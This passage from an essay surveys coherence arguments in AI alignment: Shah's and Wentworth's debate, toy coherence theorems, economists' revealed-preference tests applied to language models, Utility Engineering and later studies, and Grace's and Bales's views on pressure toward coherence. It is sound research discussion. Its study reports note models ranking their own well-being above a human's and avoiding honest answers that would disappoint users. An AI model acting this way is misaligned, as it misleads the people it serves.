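She distinguishes two versions of Rome, whereas Maurice distinguishes two versions of home. An observer who sees only the three choices can't tell which outcomes to list. This is a practical reason to prefer the mentalist reading of preferences discussed earlier, because a machine's designers would need to know which outcomes it distinguishes before they could say whether its choices were consistent.

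### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Wentworth objected that Shah's construction works less well when an observer knows everything a system would do, including in situations that never arise. Shah agreed that expected utility maximization is then a real constraint, but replied that we don't have that knowledge when we argue abstractly about "an intelligent system."

However, the utilities in the last column of the robot's table fit everything it would do in every situation, including those it never reaches. Counterfactual behavior is therefore not enough by itself, and the observer also has to decide in advance that some different histories lead to the same outcome.

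Suppose utility depends only on the last button pressed. The robot presses right second, whichever button it pressed first, which fits any utility function that ranks right above left. Now take a robot that always switches buttons for its second press. Switching from left to right requires right to be at least as good as left, and switching from right to left requires left to be at least as good as right. Only equal utilities fit, so this robot cannot be trying to end on a particular button. Economists similarly fix the outcomes when they test whether a shopper's purchases fit a utility function, as the next section explains.

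Wentworth thinks the theorems alignment writers rely on already contain a restriction of this kind, because they assume the existence of resources, such as money, that the agent would rather not waste. An observer can infer that the agent prefers X to Y if it spends resources to get from Y to X. An agent fails to be an expected utility maximizer if it ends up somewhere it could have reached by spending fewer resources in every possible case. The agent need not value the resources for their own sake. Robert, the hospital administrator, for example, wants money only because it saves lives.

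On this view, the pizza customer is incoherent, because cents are a resource and she spends them to return to where she began. To defend her, we had to assume that she cares about the sequence of trades and not about money, which Wentworth's condition rules out by assumption. The condition also makes the theory testable in some cases. Wentworth expects the theory to yield substantial claims about an *E. coli* bacterium swimming in search of food, some of which might prove false.

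Shah accepted that coherence arguments have content once someone adds resources and assumes that the agent has no preferences about how it uses them. He thought this was often easy to do for a particular system. He objected that talks and essays on AI risk add the assumption without stating it, so the conclusion appears to follow from axioms that are hard to reject. Wentworth agreed that the theorems do not by themselves establish that resources exist. He thought an argument like Omohundro's, that almost any ambitious agent needs resources, could fill the gap, but he admitted that it takes several substantial steps.

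He has also given a simpler reason to expect AI systems to be efficient with the resources people care about. Designers can measure how much a system uses, and they will train it to use less. This is a plausible prediction about designers, but a system trained to save electricity and computing time may still have no preferences about what happens to the world.

### Values only at the end

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) leaves out resources and assumes that only the state at the final time T has value in itself. At each time step, the agent chooses an action based only on the time and the current state. The state and action together determine the next state with certainty.

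In this setting, some policies are optimal only if all final states have equal value. One example is a robot that can move between any two of three rooms at each step but always stays where it is. Staying in the kitchen is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as valuable as the hall, which the robot could have reached. Staying in the hall is optimal only if the reverse is true. The same goes for every pair of rooms, so all three must have equal value. Thornley similarly said that a rock could be represented as indifferent between all options.

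To extend this reasoning to the general case, let V(s, t) be the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from state s at time t.

1. V(s, t) is the largest V(s′, t+1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach in one step. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with this largest value.
2. Suppose the agent can move to either A or B from two different states, and the policy chooses A from one and B from the other. If the policy is optimal, A must be at least as valuable as B, and B at least as valuable as A, so their values are equal.
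3. Under an optimal policy, the value of A is the value of the final state that the policy reaches from A, and likewise for B. Those two final states must therefore have equal value.
4. These equalities form chains. If a chain connects all the final states, all of them have the same value.
5. If some final states remain unconnected, we can sort them into groups of equal value. The policy's other choices rank the groups without any circles, because a circle would have merged the groups. Numbering the groups in order gives unequal values for which the policy is optimal.

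The paper adds that the result can be made approximate. If the policy is only nearly optimal, an inconsistent choice shows that the values of A and B are close, but not necessarily equal.

The theorem rules out some policies only because earlier steps carry no value. If an observer may assign any reward to each step, a large enough reward for whatever the policy does at that step makes any policy optimal, as in Shah's construction. The authors therefore see coherence as a condition on optimization "at a distance". They suggest that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as though it maximized a utility function over things far away from it. A system whose behavior fits only rewards for each immediate step is not planning for distant results.

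Restricting utility to final states constrains behaviour less if those states can record how the agent reached them. In a discussion of the toy theorem, one participant imagined an agent that can enter a building by the front or side door and then go to prize room A or B. If it chooses A from the front and B from the side, the rooms must have equal value. But if the final state includes a record of the route, "A from the front" and "A from the side" are different states, and a utility function that rewards going straight ahead fits the agent's choices. In general, if the agent always starts in the same place and no two routes lead to the same state, any route is the best way to get wherever it ends up. Wentworth accepted this as technically correct.

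The physical world may keep such records, because under the known laws of physics, information about the past survives in the exact positions and speeds of particles. In principle, an agent's preference never to use its little finger is therefore equivalent to some extremely complicated preference about air molecules in 2050. Wentworth answered that a real agent cannot observe the entire state, so a realistic theorem would have to include uncertainty. The existing proof fails once uncertainty is included, because it relies on the agent knowing which state it is in.

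The theorem also does not show that an incoherent agent wastes anything. Suppose the agent with a gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album takes the egg in one corridor and the album in another, and does the same when the egg comes with a dollar, but always prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. By the theorem, all three final states must have equal value, so no useful utility function fits. Yet the agent never takes anything worse than something it could have had. The theorem assumes one number for each final state, which is the completeness axiom again. A commenter similarly complained that most coherence theorems derive utilities from preferences, whereas this one starts with utilities.

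The same commenter agreed that utility maximizers look frightening if they care about the kinds of resources and outcomes people think about, but asked for an argument that a superintelligent system would be that kind of maximizer. Another suggested dropping the appeal to utility maximizers and stating directly that systems with preferences about the far future are dangerous, so that people could debate whether anyone will build them. This suggestion is close to Shah's position.

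### Goals as the shortest description

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's argument but thought it missed a connection between utility functions and goals. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), he proposed that a system is goal-directed when modeling it as an expected utility maximizer is the most efficient way to predict it. The model could be efficient because it saves time. Even for someone who has a chess program's source code, the easiest way to guess its next move is to ask what would help it win. The model could also be efficient because it is shorter than the alternatives.

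A program can predict the twitching robot's behaviour by printing "twitch" repeatedly. A program that models the whole world and picks the action that best satisfies Shah's utility function would be much longer and no more accurate. Fernandez therefore counts the robot as a mechanism, although a utility function fits its behaviour perfectly.

His proposal makes goal-directedness depend on the observer's abilities, or on the programming language used to measure length, though changing the language shifts the lengths by no more than a fixed amount. Shah replied that many people without technical training can best predict their laptops by assuming that the laptops pursue goals, but that these people should not conclude that the laptops will take over the world. Someone answered in the thread that a mouse is goal-directed too. On this view, how dangerous a system is depends on how powerful an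 optimizer the best model of it is.

Another commenter doubted that the definition would help designers, because they would have to work out how a proposed AI system behaves before they could tell whether a maximizer is the best model of it. By then, they could check directly whether the system would deceive them.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned a similar idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the function it optimizes. An observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of description, watches the system, and updates by Bayes' rule. They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and to whatever is in front of it. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest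 route, with some rate of error.

The table gives each description's score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the triangle's path. Lower is better, and a score one point lower means the probability was about 2.7 times higher.

| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
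| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

Neither description predicts the random path well. The agent model assigns probabilities to equally good actions only because of an added rule that splits the choice evenly among them.

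Running in circles does not count as a goal here because it is not one of the four listed. The general version of the method allows any goal that a computer program can express, but halves the goal's starting weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. A goal such as "follow exactly this path" has to include the path, so it usually has no advantage over the mechanical rule. The additional assumption is therefore a preference for simple goals, which Shah's construction lacks.

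The results depend on which models the observer allows. In another test, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon and then turned toward another. The device description scored 64.5, an agent with a fixed goal scored 92.1, and an agent that could change its goal scored 30.3. The path is therefore classified as a device's if the observer assumes that agents' goals are fixed, and as an agent's if the observer allows them to change. The distinction also weakens with unlimited computing time, because a device's program can then contain a planner that reproduces what any agent would do, which adds a fixed length to the program. To preserve the difference, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing descriptions that take a long time to run.

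A system can count as an agent without any goal inside it. DeepMind's AlphaGo program included a neural network that played Go at a high level without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a very long list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. The chess program that consists only of a table of moves would also count as an agent for this reason, although its play would not adapt to a change in the tournament's scoring.

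## How economists test for a utility function, and what the tests show for language models

Shah's construction fits any behavior because it lets the observer count every trajectory as a separate outcome. Economists who study shopping prevent this by deciding in advance that only the quantities of goods matter. They also record prices and spending, so they know which other baskets the shopper could have bought. Under these conditions, some sets of purchases fit no utility function. Since 2023, researchers have applied such tests, and looser ones, to language models.

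### Baskets that no utility function fits

A shopper *reveals* a preference for one basket over another if she buys it when the other would have cost no more. Suppose a shopper makes two visits to a market that sells only bread and cheese.

| Day | Price of bread | Price of cheese | She buys | She pays | The other day's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 bread, 2 cheese | $5 | $4 |
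| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 bread, 1 cheese | $5 | $4 |

On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and another loaf with the spare dollar. If she always prefers more food to less, she must strictly prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and another piece of cheese, so she must strictly prefer Tuesday's. No utility function can rank each basket above the other.

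The assumption that more is better is essential, because without it an observer could explain any purchase by saying that the shopper is indifferent between all baskets.

Longer circles cause the same trouble. If she buys A when she could afford B, and B when she could afford C, she must not then buy C on a day when A costs less. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out all such circles. Let pᵢ be the prices on trip i, xᵢ the basket she buys, and p·x the cost of basket x at prices p. GARP forbids any sequence of purchases x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in which

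pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·xᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n−1, and pₙ·xₙ > pₙ·x₁

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits it. A function fits if every basket the buyer chose has at least as much utility as any basket they could have afforded that day. A concave function gives the average of two baskets at least the average of their utilities. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) states the theorem without concavity. The two versions are equivalent because if any increasing function fits purchases made at fixed prices, a concave one does too.

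The bread and cheese example shows why a violation rules out a utility function. Afriat proved the converse, that choices satisfying GARP fit some utility function, by building one from the recorded prices and purchases. Suppose the shopper had bought 3 bread and 1 cheese on Monday, and 1 bread and 3 cheese on Tuesday. Each basket costs $5 on its own day and would cost $7 on the other, so GARP holds. Define a basket's utility as its cost at Monday's prices or at Tuesday's, whichever is lower. Any basket she can afford on Monday costs at most $5 at Monday's prices, so its utility is at most 5, and the basket she bought has a utility of exactly 5. The same is true on Tuesday, so both purchases maximize this utility function within her budget.

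Passing the test doesn't require much thought. A program that always spends half its budget on bread and half on cheese satisfies GARP at any prices, because it behaves as if it maximized the quantity of bread multiplied by the quantity of cheese.

### How large is the violation?

A shopper who makes one small slip in a hundred trips fails GARP just as surely as one who buys at random. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, therefore measured how much money someone could extract from a violation. An imaginary trader buys each basket on the day when the shopper doesn't want it and sells it to her on the day when she does. In the table, the trader buys Monday's basket on Tuesday for $4 and Tuesday's basket on Monday for $4, then sells each for $5. The *money pump index* is the trader's profit as a share of the shopper's spending:

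[(5 − 4) + (5 − 4)] / (5 + 5) = 2/10 = 20%

For a longer circle, the numerator is the sum, over all its trips, of what she paid minus what the next basket in the circle would have cost her that day.

Afriat proposed a different score, which later studies call the *critical cost efficiency index*, or CCEI. It measures how far we must shrink the shopper's budgets to remove the contradictions. In the example, the rejected basket always costs 80% of what she spent. If we count only baskets that cost less than 80% of her spending as ones she turned down, the contradiction disappears, so her CCEI is 0.8. A score of 1 normally means that she satisfies GARP, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that a shopper who fails GARP can also score 1 when one of the comparisons is an exact tie in cost.

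The two measures can give very different results. Suppose someone pays $100 for a lamp when a chair costs $99, and later pays $100 for the chair when the lamp costs $50. The money pump index is (1 + 50)/200, or 25.5%. But shrinking the budgets by just over 1% removes the first comparison and breaks the circle, so the CCEI is 0.99. Echenique and colleagues explain that the CCEI, Afriat's measure, depends only on the easiest comparison to remove from a circle.

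People often fail the exact test. Echenique and colleagues found that 396 of 494 American households violated GARP in their food purchases over two years. The typical violation was small, with an index of about 6%, or $12.80 of an average monthly food bill of $213. Errors in the recorded prices could account for violations of this size, although Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical test seldom rejects that explanation. In another data set, which *GARP-EFM* (2026) uses to train forecasting models, only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied GARP over 50 choices.

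A test can also be too easy to pass. If a shopper's budget grows every month while prices barely change, her purchases will rarely contradict one another, whatever she buys. Experimenters therefore choose prices that make the budgets overlap, and check how often simulated shoppers who pick at random pass.

### GPT-3.5 goes shopping

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of test on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time. The prompt told the model to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods at random prices. The test had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Each set of 25 decisions produced one CCEI score. The experimenters ran 100 sets for each version, or 10,000 decisions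 in all, and gave 347 Americans the same kinds of tasks.

| Average CCEI | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard format | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, standard format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices stated the other way round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, choice from a list of 11 baskets | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

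The second row shows a strong result by economists' standards. Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each version had no violations, while 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random had at least one. The model also bought less of a good when its price rose, and did so more reliably than people.

The model's choices became less consistent when the prices were worded differently, which weakens the evidence that it maximizes a utility function. The standard format said how many units one point would buy, and the alternative said how many points one unit would cost. "One point buys half a unit" and "one unit costs two points" describe the same budget, so the wording shouldn't affect the choices of someone maximizing a utility function over baskets. Yet in the sharing task under the alternative format, the model tended to buy relatively more of a good as it became more expensive. People also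 became less consistent when the format changed, but by a smaller amount. Chen and colleagues suggest that when a format is unfamiliar, the model copies phrases that are common in its training text, such as an equal split.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these figures do not describe current models. It is also unclear how to extend the method beyond artificial shopping tasks. Researchers who test language models have treated the prompt as a stand-in for the budget and the generated text as the chosen basket, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), but neither has a price. The survey also states that no known study had run GARP tests on models trained with newer alignment methods that relax the usual assumptions about human raters' preferences.

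### Utility Engineering

The best-known study of language models' preferences does not use budgets. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a language model two at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times, in both orders, and used the frequencies of its answers as probabilities. The study covered 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

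The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about them all. The researchers started with a random sample, then chose further pairs that looked close in utility or contained outcomes they had seldom asked about. They fitted a formula that the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed in the 1920s. It gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that the model picks x over y with probability

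P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, and both variances are 1, the model should pick the horse about 76% of the time. The fitted numbers then had to predict choices that the researchers had held back.

| Property | How the study measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How confidently a model picks one outcome across different wordings and orders | Rises with capability |
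| Transitivity | How often three random outcomes form a circle | Falls with capability, to below 1% for the largest models |
| Fit to a utility function | Accuracy on held-back choices | Rises with capability |
| Expected utility | Gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the average of its outcomes' utilities | Shrinks with capability |
| Valuing means for their ends | Whether the utility of a situation matches where it is likely to lead, in 20 small scenarios | Fits better with capability |
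| Acting on the utilities | How often a free-form answer names the outcome with the highest fitted utility | Rises to over 60% for the largest models |

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They concluded that value systems "emerge" as language models grow and that these systems guide the models' choices. They also used the fitted utilities to compute exchange rates, by which GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

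The transitivity result is substantial, because a model that settled each pair by a coin toss would form circles in a quarter of all triples. The lottery result is more interesting to an economist, because nothing in the fitting procedure forces it. The utility scale comes from how often a model wavers between outcomes, and it could easily have failed to match how the model values gambles. The researchers also tested lotteries that state no probabilities. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election should be worth the average of the utilities of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. The error on such lotteries tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of −0.68). But this trend in average error doesn't show whether any of the models would make Allais's pair of choices.

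The test of completeness is the weakest in the table. It gives more decisive models higher scores, even though an agent that is indifferent between every pair of outcomes has complete preferences. The prompt also accepts only "A" or "B", so a model with a preferential gap cannot report it.

### Option order and the missing middle answer

GPT-4o sometimes answered "A" whichever outcome came first. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked A in both orders. It chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, whatever the order. Mazeika and colleagues read the "always A" answers as a learned way of expressing indifference. They found that averaging over the two orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, made the utility function fit held-out choices much better.

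A preferential gap would produce the same improvement, because averaging turns it into a 50–50 split too. The small-improvement test that Thornley applied to the Fabergé egg could distinguish indifference from a gap. If GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it keeps answering "A" for every sum from, say, $2,500 to $5,000, it has a gap. The published example includes only three amounts and is consistent with either.

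Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the wording mattered by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, rephrasing the questions, relabeling the options and placing the questions inside long software logs. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes, so the general ranking does not come from one particular phrasing. But the 500 outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and utilities over such a wide range can correlate closely even if the order of similar outcomes changes a great deal.

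*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) revisited the finding that models value lives in some countries above lives in others, using different answer scales. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle, the scores were fairly uniform across countries. On a four-point scale without a middle, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads the exchange rates as attitudes that the model holds whether or not it is asked.

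*Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 language models two extra answers, "equal" and "it depends". On questions about stated preferences, the models chose one of these between 48.2% and 100% of the time. The study left these answers out when ranking the models' values, because no strict ranking can contain them. "Equal" is compatible with a utility function. "It depends" might reflect a gap in the model's preferences, or a question that leaves out something relevant. The rates therefore don't measure incompleteness, but they do show that models look more decided when they are forced to choose.

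### Tests on the models of 2026

The good fit has held up on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility fitting on seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus. Across four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies), the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, and never less than 88.9%.

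Zhou and Ackerman then tried to use the utilities as incentives. An agent that prefers one outcome to another should work harder when success brings about the one it prefers. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found no reliable effect on performance. The models may still have real preferences, since they might already have been doing their best or might not have believed that success would bring about the outcome. But the fitted utilities did not predict behavior outside the kind of question used to fit them.

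Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences survive small changes to the outcomes. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. A ladder about a threatened species, for instance, might run from near extinction to a secure wild population. They discarded ladders whose order was doubtful and kept 100. Each of 16 model configurations then compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each, for a total of 420,000 forced choices per configuration. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of it to that alternative, so its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome should never fall as the outcome improves.

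On average, only 59.5% of the comparisons had a rate that never fell. When the models compared the steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so the failures aren't due to confusion about which version is better. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the largest model was not the most consistent, and letting a model write out its reasoning before answering improved consistency more than size did.

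| Comparisons in which the rate never fell | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

These figures are evidence against the claim that coherence simply rises with scale, but the test can be too strict or too lenient. One small dip anywhere in seven steps counts as a failure, even though smooth rising curves fit the data closely. Yet a model that always picks the unrelated outcome passes, because its rate stays at zero and never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest scores, but its rates were unusually flat, and it had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically reliable upward trend of any model.

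Preferential gaps could also cause some of the dips. When an agent has a gap between two options, slightly improving one need not make the agent prefer it. The model's answers may therefore vary, and a forced-choice test records this as a preference that went backwards. Ajayi and colleagues call such patterns incoherent, but an agent with no preference between the ladder's outcome and the alternative has not contradicted itself. The dips were most common for religion and personal freedom, where people disagree and gaps seem plausible.

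Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to begin the task it chose, so its choices had consequences. The models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task in 900 trials, between two questions to answer in another 900, and between two professional assignments in 720. Most models chose the short version more often for dull tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would disappoint the person asking.

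Circular preferences became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 on the questions. Part of this trend comes from weaker models that favor whichever option appears in a certain position. Without these models, the correlation on the questions weakens to −0.60, and the correlation on the professional assignments is only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include these models because a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the reason. Mazeika and colleagues had treated the same habit as indifference and averaged it out. Economists would side with Wang and colleagues if the aim is to predict what a model will do, since a user sees the options in only one order.

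Buchanan and Foster avoided the problem of repeated sampling in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) by reading the scores that a model computes for each possible answer before it picks one. They treated these scores as utilities and checked six conditions, including transitivity and whether the model prefers more of a good thing. The models did well on these, but economically irrelevant features of the prompt still affected their choices. In 2023, GPT-3.5 also made orderly choices that were sensitive to presentation.

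*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several hidden rankings predict language models' choices better than a single one. The study asked models about every pair of items in several collections, including jokes and the people in a moral dilemma, using four versions of the instructions for each collection and shuffling the order of the options. The hidden rankings resemble the sets of utility functions that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok use to represent incomplete preferences, but the resemblance may be superficial. In their theory, an agent takes every function into account at once, whereas a language model might follow one ranking at a time and switch between them from prompt to prompt.

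### What would persuade an economist

An economist would give little weight to a good fit on its own. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, who warns that utility representations are easy to construct. Predicting held-back choices is a real test, but a program could pass it merely by having learned from human writing which outcomes people call good. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that overlapping training data explains why larger models have similar utilities.

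They also found that a simple formula could estimate a model's utilities from its internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. This is better evidence that the model represents utilities internally than any number of its answers would be. It doesn't show that those utilities cause the model's choices, because a value can be readable from the activity without affecting the answer.

The GPT-3.5 budget experiment has the most convincing design, although the model is obsolete. The experimenters fixed the outcomes and budgets beforehand, people took the same test, and random choices almost never passed it. An economist would want it repeated on current models, with each budget presented in both price formats and the choices pooled before scoring. A model that scored near 1 on the pooled data would be treating equivalent descriptions alike, which GPT-3.5 did not do.

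No such result would establish completeness, because a shopping experiment always ends with a purchase. Testing for completeness would require running the small-improvement test with a prompt that lets the model decline to rank the options. Ajayi and colleagues' ladders already contain the improvements this test needs, but their prompts forced a choice.

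## Whether training and competition push AI systems toward expected utility

The tests on language models gave mixed evidence on whether consistency rises with capability. According to step 2 of the alignment argument, consistency will rise until advanced systems no longer pursue dominated strategies. For that to happen, the systems themselves, their developers or their competitors would have to remove the preferences that cause losses. Grace and Bales have examined these mechanisms, and both expect some pressure toward coherence. Grace does not claim to know how strong it is, and Bales expects it to leave systems well short of expected utility maximization.

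### A force toward coherence

Grace accepts Shah's point that coherence rules out no behavior. She replies that predictions need only probabilities, and that coherence arguments can still give reason to expect some kinds of behavior more than others. An agent may have an incentive to make its own preferences consistent. Developers and selection processes may favor consistent agents, and consistent agents may do better in competition. She works through self-reform and expects the other cases to be similar.

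Her example is Assistant-Bot, a program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. If the program prefers its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these differently in each comparison, it is giving away money for nothing and has a reason to change. An observer could always suppose instead that it wanted exactly this series of deals.

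The two explanations differ only in what happens inside the program. Grace compares them to two parked cars. The couple in one are enjoying each other's company, while the couple in the other cannot agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the argument ends.

An agent that becomes coherent could in principle end up with any preferences, including those of Shah's twitching robot. Grace guesses that it usually ends up much like it was before, but with fewer conflicting preferences. For example, an agent that doesn't mind whether it trades ten or fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to come to prefer one particular sequence of trades. With a fixed rate it wastes fewer balls, so it gets more of what it already wanted. If she is right, agents usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.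 This is a plausible version of the premise that Shah said was missing, but the strength of the tendency is unknown. Grace notes that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still make the inconsistent choices Allais described.

AI Impacts lists four conditions that an agent would have to meet before the force changed it without outside help:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
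- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to bother.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

The pizza-ordering program whose kitchen stocks only two toppings fails the second condition, because its circular preferences never cost it anything. An agent that does lose money might also find an easier remedy than becoming coherent. A commenter on Grace's argument suggested that it could patch itself against the one money pump it keeps encountering. It would then have little reason to change its other preferences.

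### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Grace doubts that a truly incoherent agent should want to reform by its own lights, though she assumes for her argument that such agents often do. The pizza customer prefers a dollar to 99 cents, so ending up with the same slice and one cent less is a loss. But she considered each swap that got her there an improvement. By her own preferences, the same change is both bad and good, and she can't use those preferences to decide which judgment to trust.

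An agent with two prices for the same good has a simpler form of this problem. Suppose it considers both $1 and $2 a fair price for an apple, whether it is buying or selling. Buying an apple for $2 and selling it for $1 leaves it a dollar poorer, while buying for $1 and selling for $2 leaves it a dollar richer. It considers all these trades fair, so by its own valuations it is equally well off with any amount of money. If it also values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. Such an agent can justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent.

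People usually seem to notice conflicts in their preferences, treat them as mistakes and correct them. But a machine's response depends on its design, so the claim that machines will do the same needs its own evidence.

Developers do not face this difficulty, because they can judge waste by their own preferences. But then they push the system toward what they want, which may not be the same as coherence. Grace imagines a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The creature is consistent, since it treats a red ball on Tuesday as a different good, and it has no internal reason to change. An owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball would still want to fix a machine that spent $15 on one because it was Tuesday.

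Shah replied that Grace had misunderstood what he was arguing against. He accepted that an agent that cares about reasonably simple things does better if it cares about them consistently, but he disputed the claim that a system will care about things *because* it is intelligent. He thought a superintelligent expert system might not care about anything, and that it was questionable whether GPT-3 did. Grace then distinguished agents that weakly have goals from agents that strongly have them, and she and Shah largely agreed. Coherence may pull an agent from weak goals toward strong ones, but it probably has no such effect on systems with no goals at all.

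Ngo's objection, described earlier, is more basic. Until someone explains which internal features count as preferences, he does not know what it means to say that a real machine with weak goals has reason to become an expected utility maximizer. The claim is clear for a chess program that chooses moves to reach the highest position score, but much less clear for a language model, whose choices change with the order of the options.

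### Why full protection may not pay

Bales divides the alignment argument into three claims and rejects each: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that knowing a system maximizes expected utility would let us predict its behavior.

His first argument against the claim that AI will avoid exploitation is that some organizations remain exploitable despite strong competition. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows.

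| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one, even though every director's own preferences are transitive. Democracies can do something similar over time, as each new government reverses the last. Bales infers that such preferences seldom cause serious trouble, or that the procedures that produce them have benefits that outweigh the trouble. He calls the comparison with AI suggestive, which seems right, but it is limited because a developer can retrain a model and a board cannot retrain its directors.

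He also considers whether intelligence makes agents *more* exploitable. Many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. One explanation is that a more intelligent agent makes finer distinctions and forms preferences about them, so it has more comparisons to keep consistent.

Bales's main argument weighs the benefits of protection against money pumps against its drawbacks. Protection is useful only against pumps that someone might run. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to use them and be able to supply the trades. If an AI system has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect the agent from fraud, threats or trading losses to rivals who understand the stock market better, so an adversary who can't pump the agent can try one of these methods instead.

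Competition can even protect an incoherent agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Laibson and Yariv's 2007 work on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences depart from expected utility. If several waiters compete for the pizza customer's cents, for example, they could undercut one another until she can keep swapping in circles for free. A waiter with no rivals could still charge her.

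Developers who spend time removing a system's inconsistencies have less time to teach it about, say, financial markets, which might save it more money. Removing inconsistencies can also have a drawback for a system that designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and gives its successor transitive preferences by making it prefer A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C, so by its standards the successor is paying to make things worse.

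Bales therefore expects optimization to reduce exploitability most in situations that systems often face and where people could exploit them. A system might then look like an expected utility maximizer in most of its dealings with humans but violate the axioms elsewhere.

### From avoiding exploitation to predicting behavior

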